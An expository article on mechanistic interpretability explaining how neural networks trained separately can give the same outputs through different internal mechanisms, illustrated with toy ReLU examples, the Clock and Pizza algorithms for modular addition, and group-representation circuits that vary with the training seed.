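# Different internal mechanisms behind the same behavior in separately trained neural networks

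## What it means for two networks to behave alike and differ inside

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. An automatic procedure starts the weights at random values and adjusts them, example after example, until the network's outputs are close enough to the desired ones. Running the procedure twice produces two networks with different weights. The two often perform about equally well, but they may arrive at their answers in different ways. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs, have found pairs of networks that give the same answers but compute them differently. They have also found the same internal structures in networks of quite different design.

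### Basic terms

A training run takes a network from random starting weights to a finished model. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Everything else is the recipe: the architecture (how the network's parts connect), the data, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights) and its settings. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, identifies an individual model in much the same way, by its architecture, initial weights and training data. Two runs of the same recipe that differ only in seed are about as closely matched as separate training runs can be.

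A neural network passes values through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The units' values for a given input are the network's activations. Most of today's language models are transformers, in which each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the residual stream as a shared memory. Attention heads move information between positions, and layers of ordinary units work on each position separately.

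A mechanism is the internal causal process that turns a network's input into its output. Researchers usually describe mechanisms in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of units. A circuit is a set of the network's components and their connections that researchers think produces a particular behavior. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes an example of both in the image classifier InceptionV1. Some of the network's units detect curved edges at a particular angle. In the circuit behind these curve detectors, each one receives input from simpler detectors in an earlier layer, with positive weights from those of similar orientation and negative weights from those of opposite orientation.

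Observing a network's activations shows only which ones accompany which inputs and outputs. To find out what an activation causes, researchers intervene by deleting it or replacing it with the activation from another input, then check whether the output changes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) build this test into their definition of a feature. A feature's activation must both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect how that concept shows up in the model's behavior.

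Philosophers distinguish a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, from its causal basis, the internal properties that produce the behavior. For example, two garden gates may both swing shut when released, one because a spring pulls it and the other because it hangs on slanted hinges and falls shut under its own weight. The gates have the same disposition but different causal bases, which philosophers call multiple realization. Someone who only opens and releases the gates cannot tell them apart, but if the spring is cut or rusts through, that gate stops closing. A trained network's disposition is its tendency to give certain outputs for certain inputs, and its mechanism is the causal basis.

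### Two senses of "the same behavior"

Two networks behave alike in the strict sense if they give the same output on every possible input. They then compute the same function, so no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish them. In a looser sense, two networks behave alike if they reach the same score on a sample of inputs. Researchers can observe only this looser likeness, except in very small networks, so Barez and colleagues define the behavioral study of a model as the study of its outputs on a finite test set.

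XOR, a standard toy task, shows how much the strict and loose senses can differ. The network must output 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network with two ReLU units can solve it by computing ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), which is the distance between the inputs. Another two-unit network can compute ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1). Both are right on all four pairs of zeros and ones, but at a = b = ½ the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. Training can also produce such differences without anyone designing them. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights. They found six distinct solutions, in two families that solve the task with different functions.

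Equal scores are weak evidence that two models behave alike, even on the test inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, describes disagreement as a popular choice. This simple measure is the share of inputs on which two models' predictions differ. Two classifiers that are each 90 percent accurate may make identical mistakes and never disagree, or they may err on separate inputs and disagree on 20 percent of the test. At 99 percent accuracy, they can disagree on at most 2 percent. Two highly accurate models must therefore agree on nearly all of the test, regardless of how they behave on other inputs.

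Two models can also be right and wrong on the same inputs without behaving alike, because their wrong answers may differ. Error consistency, one of the measures in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), starts from the share of inputs on which both models are correct or both are wrong, so it counts two different wrong answers as a match. Measures of this kind compare only inputs and outputs, so they can be used on commercial models whose weights are secret, but not to determine how either model reached its answer.

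### Three senses of "different inside"

In the mildest case, two networks differ internally only in their weights. This happens when the hidden units of a layer (the units between input and output) are put in a new order and each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. The table of weights changes, but every unit still receives, computes and passes on what it did before. A layer of n units can be ordered in n! ways, and the number of equivalent versions of a network is the product of these factorials over its hidden layers, according to *Hyper-Representations* (2024). Two hidden layers of ten units each already allow about 13 trillion versions. The versions also remain equivalent during training, because the weight updates are reordered in the same way.

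Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the network's output unchanged. Theiss and colleagues include this rescaling in their catalog of function-preserving changes. Attention heads have no natural order within a layer either. Trott points out that even when two models have the same architecture and data, there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in both. Researchers who compare networks weight by weight would therefore find differences between almost any two runs, including runs with the same mechanism.

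Two networks can also go through the same steps using different components. One attention head may perform a step in one training run, while a head in another layer, or several heads together, may perform it in the next. *Position* (2026), a call for more research on how training shapes models, cites Rivière and Trott (2025), who found that the heads most responsible for telling apart the senses of an ambiguous word sit in different layers between language models trained with different random seeds. Reordering heads within a layer cannot remove this difference.

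The deepest difference is one of algorithm, where the networks take different steps and compute different intermediate quantities on the way to the same answer. Clock and Pizza, two proposed ways for a network to add numbers on a circle, are a disputed example. A simpler one fits in two lines of arithmetic. Consider networks that compute max(a, b), the larger of two numbers, and that have a direct linear path from input to output beside their hidden units. One network computes

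a + ReLU(b − a).

It starts from a and adds the amount, if any, by which b exceeds a. Another network computes

(a + b)/2 + [ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)]/2.

The second network starts from the midpoint of the two numbers and adds half the distance between them. The two formulas give the same result for every pair of numbers, so these networks behave alike in the strict sense. For a = 3 and b = 5, the first network computes 3 + 2 and the second computes 4 + 1, so both output 5.

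Both networks contain the unit ReLU(b − a), and on this input its activation is 2 in both. Deleting it makes the first network output 3 and the midpoint network output 4. A researcher who studied only the first network could correctly report that it always returns a without this unit. This isn't true of the midpoint network, which then returns the average of a and b whenever b is larger.

A third network shows why a single deletion can mislead. It computes a + ReLU(b − a)/2 + ReLU(b − a)/2, which is the first network's algorithm with one hidden unit's contribution split equally between two identical units.

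| Network, with a = 3 and b = 5 | Intact | One ReLU(b − a) unit deleted | All hidden units deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + ReLU(b − a) | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| The same, with the unit split into two halves | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Midpoint plus half the distance | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Deleting one of the two halves gives exactly the same result as the deletion in the midpoint network, for all values of a and b. Someone who ran only that experiment would group together the two networks with different algorithms and separate the two that share an algorithm. Deleting all the hidden units gives the right grouping, because it leaves only the starting point, which is a in one case and the midpoint in the other.

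No relabeling or rescaling matches one hidden unit with two, but one could still call the midpoint network a rewriting of the first. ReLU(a − b) always equals (a − b) + ReLU(b − a), and substituting this into the midpoint formula turns it into the first one. Theiss and colleagues draw on the algebra behind this identity: ReLU is the sum of a linear function and one that ignores the sign of its input, which allows whole groups of units in a ReLU network to change together without changing the function the network computes. Anyone who wants to predict the effect of a deletion still has to know which of the two networks they have.

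Comparing two networks' overall activations does not reliably show whether they work the same way inside. A common method records how similar a network's hidden activations are for each pair of inputs, then correlates this table of similarities with another network's. Theiss and colleagues applied it to networks with one hidden layer and more units than the function required. The tables could be nearly uncorrelated for networks that computed exactly the same function, and highly correlated for networks that computed different ones. Much of this is due to the extra units, because they allow a network to have activations that cancel out or go unused downstream and so don't affect its output.

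### The universality hypothesis

Interpretability researchers spend months studying one network, usually hoping to learn something about others. The universality hypothesis, that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits, would justify this hope. Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as one of three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks. They had seen curve detectors and one other low-level feature in four image classifiers with different architectures, and they called their evidence anecdotal.

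*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes a strong and a weak form of the hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that such models share general principles but implement them with features and circuits that are partly arbitrary. If two runs of the same training recipe had produced the two max networks, they would refute strong universality for that task but be consistent with the weak form, since both networks correct a linear first guess with a ReLU of the difference.

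Barez and colleagues use weak universality to mean that models converge on the same algorithms or computational patterns, perhaps with different internal representations, and strong universality to mean that the representations converge too. Training runs that share a broad principle but use different algorithms could therefore meet Chughtai and colleagues' definition of weak universality but not Barez and colleagues' definition. Chughtai and colleagues' older definitions are more useful for comparing seeds, because they include networks that share only a general principle.

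Researchers disagree about how much interpretability would lose if universality fails. Sawant and Krejčí consider the effort to understand large language models practically doomed if it does, since every network could have its own procedure for the same task. Olah and colleagues are less pessimistic. They compare the study of circuits to cell biology and ask whether anyone would study cells in general if each species had cells with entirely different parts. If universality is true in the strongest sense, they write, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" that applies to many models. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few especially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Chughtai and colleagues argue that if universality holds, insights from small models would transfer to the large ones in actual use, and that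 otherwise the field should put its effort into automated techniques that work directly on large models.

Olah and colleagues have the stronger argument about single networks. Deleting ReLU(b − a) from a network yields a true result about that network, whether or not other networks are built the same way. If universality fails, we just can't assume that the result holds for other networks. But *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) warns that if small networks can learn unrelated circuits for one task, a single large language model may contain many of them at once, and finding them all could become combinatorially hard. This is a conjecture, and the same paper disputes the small-network evidence behind it.

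A medical researcher might train a model on data about a disease, find a circuit in it and take the circuit as a clue to the disease. But the circuit may reflect the model's random starting weights as much as the disease. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns against treating such a circuit as a definitive account until it has appeared consistently in several runs from different starting weights.

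The easiest test of strong universality is to compare runs that differ only in random seed, because their architecture, data and settings are the same. If a circuit does not recur across these runs, there is little reason to expect it in a larger model or in one trained on other data. Yet according to *Position*, researchers who identify a circuit in GPT-2 Small, a language model used in many interpretability studies, typically do not know whether the same circuit exists in a model trained with a different seed, in the larger GPT-2 Medium or at an earlier point in training.

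## Clock and Pizza: two ways a network can add on a circle

Modular addition is addition that starts again from zero at a fixed number p, as the hours do on a clock face. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because dividing 13 by 12 leaves a remainder of 1, which is written 10 + 3 = 1 mod 12. The task suits comparisons between networks because researchers can check every input. With p = 59, there are only 3,481 pairs of numbers. Two networks that get every pair right give the same answer on every possible input, even if they score the possible answers differently.

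Researchers have described two algorithms that small transformers use to do this sum, both of which place the numbers on a circle. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, much as a clock's hand moves forward by three hours. The Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers and gets the answer from that point's direction.

### Numbers as points on a circle

A network receives a and b as bare symbols, and nothing in the input shows that 4 comes after 3. The network's first step, the embedding, replaces each symbol with a vector learned in training. Finally, the network gives every candidate answer c a score, called a logit, and predicts the candidate with the highest logit.

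After training, the embedding often contains circles. In a suitable plane, the number t lies near the point

(cos wt, sin wt), where w = 2πk/p.

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. With p = 12 and k = 1, consecutive numbers are 30° apart, as on a clock. With k = 5 they are 150° apart, so the order around the circle is 0, 5, 10, 3 and so on. A trained network usually has several circles of different frequencies, each in its own plane.

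### The Clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the Clock from a one-layer transformer with p = 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the possible pairs. The network first memorized these, and only after about 10,000 passes through the data did it answer nearly all the other pairs correctly. They called its algorithm Fourier multiplication. The name Clock comes from Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*. For one circle, the steps are:

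1. Place a at the angle wa and b at the angle wb.
2. Add the angles, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb and sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.
3. Score each candidate c by cos(w(a + b)) · cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) · sin wc.

The score in the last step simplifies to the Clock's logit:

cos(w(a + b − c)).

The logit for c reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. On the 12-hour circle, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. The logit for 1 is therefore 1, while its neighbors 0 and 2 each get cos 30°, or 0.866.

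The second step requires multiplication, because each identity contains products of a coordinate of a and a coordinate of b. A layer with fixed weights can only add its inputs in fixed proportions. An attention head can multiply, because it computes a weight for each position and scales the information from that position by that weight. If both the weight and the information depend on the input numbers, the head's output contains their product.

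In Nanda and colleagues' main network, two of the four heads multiplied in this way, each for a single frequency. The other two heads strengthened the embedding. The network relied on five frequencies, so the layer of ReLU units had to compute the products for the remaining three. Nanda and colleagues showed that the sums of angles were present in that layer's activations but did not explain how the ReLU units produced them.

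Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network used these frequencies by deleting one frequency at a time from the logits. The loss, a measure of error that training reduces, rose sharply for each of the five key frequencies and did not rise for the others. Deleting everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70 percent. A weighted sum of five Clock logits, one per key frequency, accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the network's actual logits.

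Even an exact Clock benefits from using several circles. With p = 113 and frequency 14, a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer. At frequency 35, the same candidate scores −0.990, so its total over the two frequencies is far below that of the correct answer. The other frequencies lower the totals of other wrong candidates that score almost as high as the correct answer at a single frequency.

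Nanda and colleagues also trained the same architecture with four other seeds and found the same algorithm each time, but with three or four key frequencies that differed from seed to seed. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) treats the Clock as the known mechanism of the standard network. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends it to multiplication, which a network can turn into addition by using logarithms for whole numbers.

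### The Pizza

The Pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but never multiplies a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. Zhong and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. Place a and b on the circle, as in the Clock.
2. Average the two points to get their midpoint.
3. Double the midpoint's angle while keeping its length.
4. Score each candidate c by how well the result lines up with the position of c.

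The geometry of the midpoint explains why this works. The standard formulas for sums of cosines and sines give

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint's direction depends on the sum a + b, and its distance from the center depends on the difference a − b. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum c therefore lie on one line through the center, at the angle wc/2. The regions closest to each line look like pairs of opposite pizza slices, which give the algorithm its name. The network only averages two vectors. It doesn't have to compute the product in the formula, because the product just describes where the average lies.

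In the example of 10 + 3, the two points are (0.5, −0.866) and (0, 1). Their midpoint is (0.25, 0.067), which is 0.259 from the center at an angle of 15°. It falls on the line for 1, since the lines on a 12-hour circle are 15° apart. Doubling the angle gives 30°, the position of 1 on the circle.

After doubling, the logit is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock's logit multiplied by the length of the midpoint. For 10 + 3, the correct answer gets a logit of 0.259 and its neighbors get 0.224, so the margin is 0.035, compared with 0.134 in the Clock.

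Doubling an angle exactly also requires multiplication, since cos 2t = cos²t − sin²t. But absolute values give a close approximation. The difference of squares factors into

cos 2t = (|cos t| − |sin t|) · (|cos t| + |sin t|).

The second factor always lies between 1 and √2, or about 1.41. Leaving it out gives

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

The two sides always have the same sign, are equal at every multiple of 45°, and never differ by more than about 0.17. ReLU units can compute absolute values easily, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The same method with the axes turned by 45° approximates sin 2t.

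For a midpoint (x, y), the network can therefore compute |x| − |y| as the new horizontal coordinate and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 as the vertical one. In the example, these are 0.183 and 0.095, which give an angle of 27.4° instead of 30°, but the nearest number on the circle is still 1. Because of the absolute values, a midpoint on the opposite side of the center gives the same result, which is correct because opposite directions have the same doubled angle.

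### Opposite pairs and how several circles repair them

The Pizza fails when a and b lie opposite each other. On the 12-hour circle, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8. The correct answers are 8 and 10, but the center has no direction, so all twelve logits are zero for both pairs. The Clock handles these pairs as well as any others.

If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Model A, one of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks with p = 59, has circles of frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The numbers 0 and 26 are almost opposite on the frequency-17 circle, where their midpoint has a length of only 0.027. The length is 0.53 on the frequency-3 circle and 0.34 on the frequency-44 circle, so adding the logits from all three circles leaves a usable signal for this pair.

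Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing circles from the embedding. With one circle left, Model A answered 32.8 percent of the pairs correctly, and its errors occurred at particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. When they kept the six directions along which the embedding varied most, enough for three circles, accuracy rose to 91.4 percent.

They also found that each main circle had a companion with twice its frequency. Numbers that are nearly opposite on the main circle are close together on the companion, so the weak pairs of one are strong pairs of the other. The companion's logit is

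−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w still belongs to the main circle. No angle doubling is necessary here, because the embedding has already doubled the angles and averaging halves them again. For 1 and 7 on the 12-hour circle, both numbers lie at 60° on the companion. Its logit is highest for 8, which is the correct answer.

The companion alone would be wrong for many other pairs, such as 1 and 1, where it gives 8 a higher logit than the correct answer, 2, so it has to be weaker than the main circle. If it counts half as much, the two together multiply the Clock's logit by |cos(w(a − b)/2)| − ½ · cos(w(a − b)). This factor stays between 0.5 and 0.75 for every pair, so every answer on the 12-hour circle is correct.

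Zhong and colleagues report that the fully trained Model A reached 99.7 percent accuracy without the companions and 100 percent with them. They suspect that the companions form early to compensate for the weak pairs and later shrink under weight decay, a training rule that keeps weights small.

### Two trained networks

Model A is a one-layer transformer with constant attention, which gives both inputs the same fixed weight. Model B has the same basic design but learns its attention. Zhong and colleagues conclude that Model A uses the Pizza algorithm and Model B uses the Clock algorithm. One sentence at the start of their fourth section swaps the two, but this is clearly an error, because it contradicts their measurements and the rest of the paper.

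| | Model A (Pizza) | Model B (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Constant | Learned |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Gradient symmetricity measures whether a logit responds the same way to small changes in the two embeddings. For a sample of inputs and candidate answers, Zhong and colleagues computed the logit's gradient for each embedding, which is the direction of change that raises the logit fastest. They then averaged the cosine similarity of the two gradients. A network that uses only the sum of the embeddings has identical gradients and scores 100 percent. In an ideal Clock, the gradient for a depends on b and the gradient for b depends on a, and the similarity averages zero.

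Model A's high score is weak evidence for the Pizza. Constant attention feeds the sum of the two embeddings into the rest of the network, so the architecture itself makes the gradients nearly symmetric. The score does rule out a Clock that multiplies the two embeddings separately. Model B's score is also well above zero, the score of an ideal Clock, which suggests that part of its computation treats the inputs additively.

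Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference a − b. Zhong and colleagues calculated how much this logit varies among pairs with the same difference, averaged that over all differences, and divided the average by the logit's variation over all pairs. The value is near 0 if the difference almost determines the logit, as in the Pizza, and near 1 if the difference has little effect. They typically saw values from 0 to 0.4 for the Pizza and from 0.4 to 1 for the Clock. Where the two measures disagreed, they used distance irrelevance to identify the Pizza and gradient symmetricity to exclude the Clock.

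Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle of Model A at a time and compared all the resulting logits with the Pizza and Clock formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance for each of the three circles, and the Clock formula about 75 percent. Because the formulas share the factor cos(w(a + b − c)), the Clock formula would explain about 80 percent even in a perfect Pizza, so the 75 percent is not evidence that Model A partly uses a Clock.

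Later researchers have questioned whether the two measures separate the architectures. *On the geometry and topology of representations* repeats both measurements on many more networks and finds cases in which neither measure distinguishes constant from learned attention. That paper and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of one algorithm.

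### How the hidden layer doubles the angle

Zhong and colleagues confirmed that Model A doubles the midpoint's angle, mainly by running inputs through the network and examining the results. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained in *Modular addition without black-boxes* how the ReLU units in such networks double the angle. They studied one-layer transformers with constant attention, p = 59 and 512 hidden units.

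Almost every unit works mainly with one frequency. Its incoming weights measure how far the midpoint extends in a certain direction, and an angle φ, the unit's phase, describes that direction. Apart from the midpoint's length, the unit computes ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)). Its outgoing weight to candidate c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). The outgoing phase is twice the incoming one, and in the main network a straight line through the phases fits this relation with an R² above 0.99. (R² is the share of variance that a fit explains.)

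With many units whose phases are spread around the circle, the sum of their contributions approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a + b − c)),

taken over a full turn of φ. Substituting θ = w(a + b)/2 + φ shows why. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)), and integrating over θ leaves only a constant times cos(w(a + b − c)). Each unit contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve, as in an introductory calculus course. The rectangle's height comes from the unit's phase and its width from the size of the unit's weights.

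The absolute-value trick is a small case of the same sum. It needs four absolute values, or eight ReLU units, whose phases are 45° apart. A trained network has many more units per circle, at less regular phases, so its sum has many more rectangles, and they are narrower.

In the main network, the rectangle approximation differed from the exact integral by 3 to 5 percent on average, depending on the frequency. Yip and colleagues also derived an upper limit on this error from the weights alone. The limit was between 48 and 70 percent, far above the actual error but below the 100 percent that would result from estimating the integral as zero. They take this as proof that their explanation captures real structure in the weights.

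They also found that the Clock formula fitted the complete logits better than the Pizza formula did, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. This seemed to contradict the Pizza account, but it happens because most units also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. That response adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)), the same expression as the logit of Zhong and colleagues' companion circles. The term strengthens the logits where the Pizza is weak and makes the total depend less on the difference between a and b.

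When Yip and colleagues kept only the absolute-value part of each ReLU, the result reversed, with an R² of 0.99 for the Pizza and 0.85 for the Clock. Zhong and colleagues' 99 percent is compatible with this, because isolating a main circle removes its companion circle. A network can therefore compute its answer with a Pizza and still have complete logits that look like a Clock's, so someone who compared only those logits with the two formulas would choose the wrong algorithm.

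### Attention, width and seed

To find out when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate between 0 and 1. At 0 the attention is constant, as in Model A, and at 1 it is fully learned, as in Model B. Values in between mix the two patterns. Yip and colleagues reverse this scale. In one set of runs, Zhong and colleagues kept the width (the number of values in the residual stream) at 128 and varied the attention rate. In another, they also varied the width, from 32 to 512.

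At low attention rates the networks with circular embeddings mostly used the Pizza, and at high rates mostly the Clock. At a fixed width, the change was fairly sharp. When width and attention rate both varied, the boundary was almost a straight line, and wider networks needed a higher attention rate to mostly use the Clock. Zhong and colleagues explain this by the balance between attention and the ordinary layers, which gain capacity with width while an attention weight remains a single number. Networks near the boundary may use some circles as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

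The boundary is only a tendency, since networks with learned attention can also use the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues trained networks of width 1,024 with fully learned attention and, after several tries, obtained one with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5 percent, which both fit the Pizza. They also saw a Pizza-like pattern early in the training of a network with learned attention, but it later faded.

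Replacing ReLU with a smoother function, giving the two inputs separate embeddings or adding an equals sign to the input produced similar results. In networks with one hidden layer and no attention, the way the two embeddings were combined mattered much more. When they were concatenated into one longer vector instead of added, they were less often circular, and distance irrelevance was very high.

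Most of this contrast comes from the recipe, since Model A and Model B have different architectures. The paper's abstract mentions both initialization and settings as causes of different algorithms. But in the main experiments, Zhong and colleagues drew a new attention rate at random for each run, so hardly any two runs shared a recipe. The network of width 1,024 comes closer to showing an effect of the seed, since it took several tries, but they don't report what the other tries produced.

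Stronger evidence about seeds comes from experiments that kept the architecture and settings fixed. In Nanda and colleagues' five runs, the networks all used the Clock, but with different frequencies. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with constant attention, changing only the seed, which also determined the training pairs. Most networks had three to five key frequencies, spread roughly evenly over the possible values.

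The networks also differed in how closely they approximated the integral. In 100 of the 151, every unit had the same main frequency in its incoming and outgoing weights, and another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions among their 512 units. Of those 100 networks, 78 had phases that followed the doubling rule closely for all key frequencies, but only 54 had phases spread roughly evenly around the circle. With the training recipe fixed, the seed changed the frequencies and the quality of the approximation far more clearly than it changed the algorithm.

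### Networks without circles

The diagram of Clocks and Pizzas also covers only a minority of the successful networks. Among the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy, only 34.31 percent had circular embeddings. The share was lower in deeper networks: 9.95 percent with two layers, 11.55 percent with three and 6.08 percent with four. Zhong and colleagues removed the networks without circular embeddings before plotting the boundary, but they also show the unfiltered results, which are noisier.

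The test for a circular embedding takes the four directions along which the embedding varies most and measures how closely each follows a wave of a single frequency. The four scores must average at least 99.5 percent. Some networks that contain circles may fail, because two circles of nearly equal size can blend in these directions.

Other networks clearly arrange the numbers differently. In one, the numbers lie in a line along the embedding's main direction, and in another they trace a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these networks for later work, so they identify neither a Clock nor a Pizza in about two thirds of the successful one-layer networks.

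## Networks trained on other groups: which circuits each seed selects

Modular addition belongs to a large family of tasks in which a network combines two elements of a finite group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members to get a member of the same set. The rule must be associative, one member (the identity) must leave all others unchanged, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 112 under addition mod 113 form a group called the cyclic group C113. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another, the permutation group S5. Two rearrangements are combined by carrying out one after the other. The order matters, and the product ab means that b is carried out first.

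Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks on seven groups to test the universality hypothesis. Mathematicians know every basic way of writing a finite group's elements as matrices, so researchers can list the options in advance and record which ones each seed selects.

### Group elements as matrices

A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns a square matrix ρ(a) to every element a of the group, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements:

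ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

For addition mod n, the natural choice is to represent k by a rotation through θ = 2πk/n, whose matrix has rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). Multiplying two of these matrices adds their angles, as the Clock does. When n = 12, for example, multiplying the matrices for 10 and 3 gives the matrix for 1.

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. For the rotation it is 2 cos θ, which is largest when θ = 0 and the matrix leaves everything in place. The same holds for every representation of a finite group by real matrices: the trace is largest when the matrix is the identity matrix. Chughtai and colleagues built an algorithm on this fact:

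1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c.

The product in the last step equals ρ(abc⁻¹). If c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity and the trace reaches its maximum. With the rotation matrices of frequency k, the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the Clock's logit. The Clock is therefore this algorithm applied to a cyclic group, and each of its frequencies is a separate representation.

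Every representation is a combination of irreducible ones, which do not split into smaller parts, and S5 has seven of these. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every permutation, so it is useless for the task. The sign representation assigns +1 to permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices that permute five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Multiplying it by the sign gives another representation of the same size, called standard-sign. The remaining three have five, five and six dimensions.

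Each representation gives the right answer its highest score, so a network can add up the scores from several of them. The sign representation is not enough alone, because all 60 candidates with the right sign tie. In the standard representation, the score of a candidate c is a trace, which equals the number of objects that ab and c move to the same place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and a candidate that differs from it by one swap scores 2.

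### Evidence from one network

Chughtai and colleagues first studied a single network trained on S5, with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units and no attention. They compared its logits for all inputs and candidates with the traces of each representation. The cosine similarity was 0.509 for the sign representation, 0.767 for the standard representation, and zero for the others. Because traces of different irreducible representations are orthogonal, the squares of these similarities add up, so the two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with the approximation based on these two representations reduced the loss by 70 percent.

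The weights also reflected only the standard and sign representations. The embeddings spanned just 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, 16 for the entries of the standard representation's 4 × 4 matrix and one for the sign. Of the hidden units, 119 used the standard representation, seven used the sign, and two were never active.

Chughtai and colleagues then deleted parts of the hidden layer's activations. Deleting the directions that carried ρ(ab) for the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 of random guessing. Deleting those for the sign representation raised it only to 0.0009. Deleting the directions for ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately made no difference.

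The weak point was the multiplication in the second step. For the sign, Chughtai and colleagues could read it from the weights, because four ReLU units can compute

|s + t| − |s − t| = 2st

for two signs s and t. They could not show how ReLU units multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. The product ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3 percent of the variance in the standard units, compared with 76.7 percent for ρ(a) and ρ(b) together. The figure of 84.8 percent was also the highest among four seeds. In the other three networks of this design, the traces explained 39, 59 and 60 percent of the logits. Chughtai and colleagues attributed the gap to ReLU units multiplying only approximately.

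### What changed with the seed

The wider comparison covered seven groups and two architectures, the one-hidden-layer network and a one-layer transformer, with four seeds each. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that all the networks used the algorithm but with different representations. The table lists the representations some of these networks used, in the order they learned them. A5 is the group of 60 even permutations of five objects, and 3d and 5d are three- and five-dimensional representations.

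| Seed | S5, one hidden layer | S5, transformer | A5, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sign, standard-sign, standard, 5d-a | sign, standard-sign | 3d-a, 3d-b |
| 2 | sign, standard | sign, standard-sign | 3d-a, 3d-b |
| 3 | sign, standard, 5d-b | sign, standard | 5d-a, 3d-b, 3d-a |
| 4 | sign, standard | sign, standard | standard |

The first and fourth A5 transformers both had almost no error but had no representations in common, so studying one would not reveal the representation-specific circuits in the other. The seeds overlapped more on S5. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 one-hidden-layer networks on this group and found the sign and standard representations most often. Standard-sign and the two five-dimensional representations were less common, and no network used the six-dimensional one. Most networks used two representations, but some used more.

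Addition mod 113 has 56 possible frequencies, since k and 113 − k give the same circle. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five, which can be chosen in 3,819,816 ways. No frequency suits the task better than another, because 113 is prime and multiplying all the numbers by a suitable constant turns any frequency into any other. Chughtai and colleagues' four transformers used three or four frequencies each, and only frequency 56 appeared in more than one.

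The one-hidden-layer networks used 10 to 15 frequencies on the same task, and no frequency occurred in all four networks. These counts probably overstate the number of independent choices. In the second network, the last five of the eleven listed frequencies are each twice an earlier one, a pattern that Yip and colleagues traced to units responding weakly at double their main frequency. The transformers still used fewer representations than the simpler networks on nearly every group, although they had more parameters.

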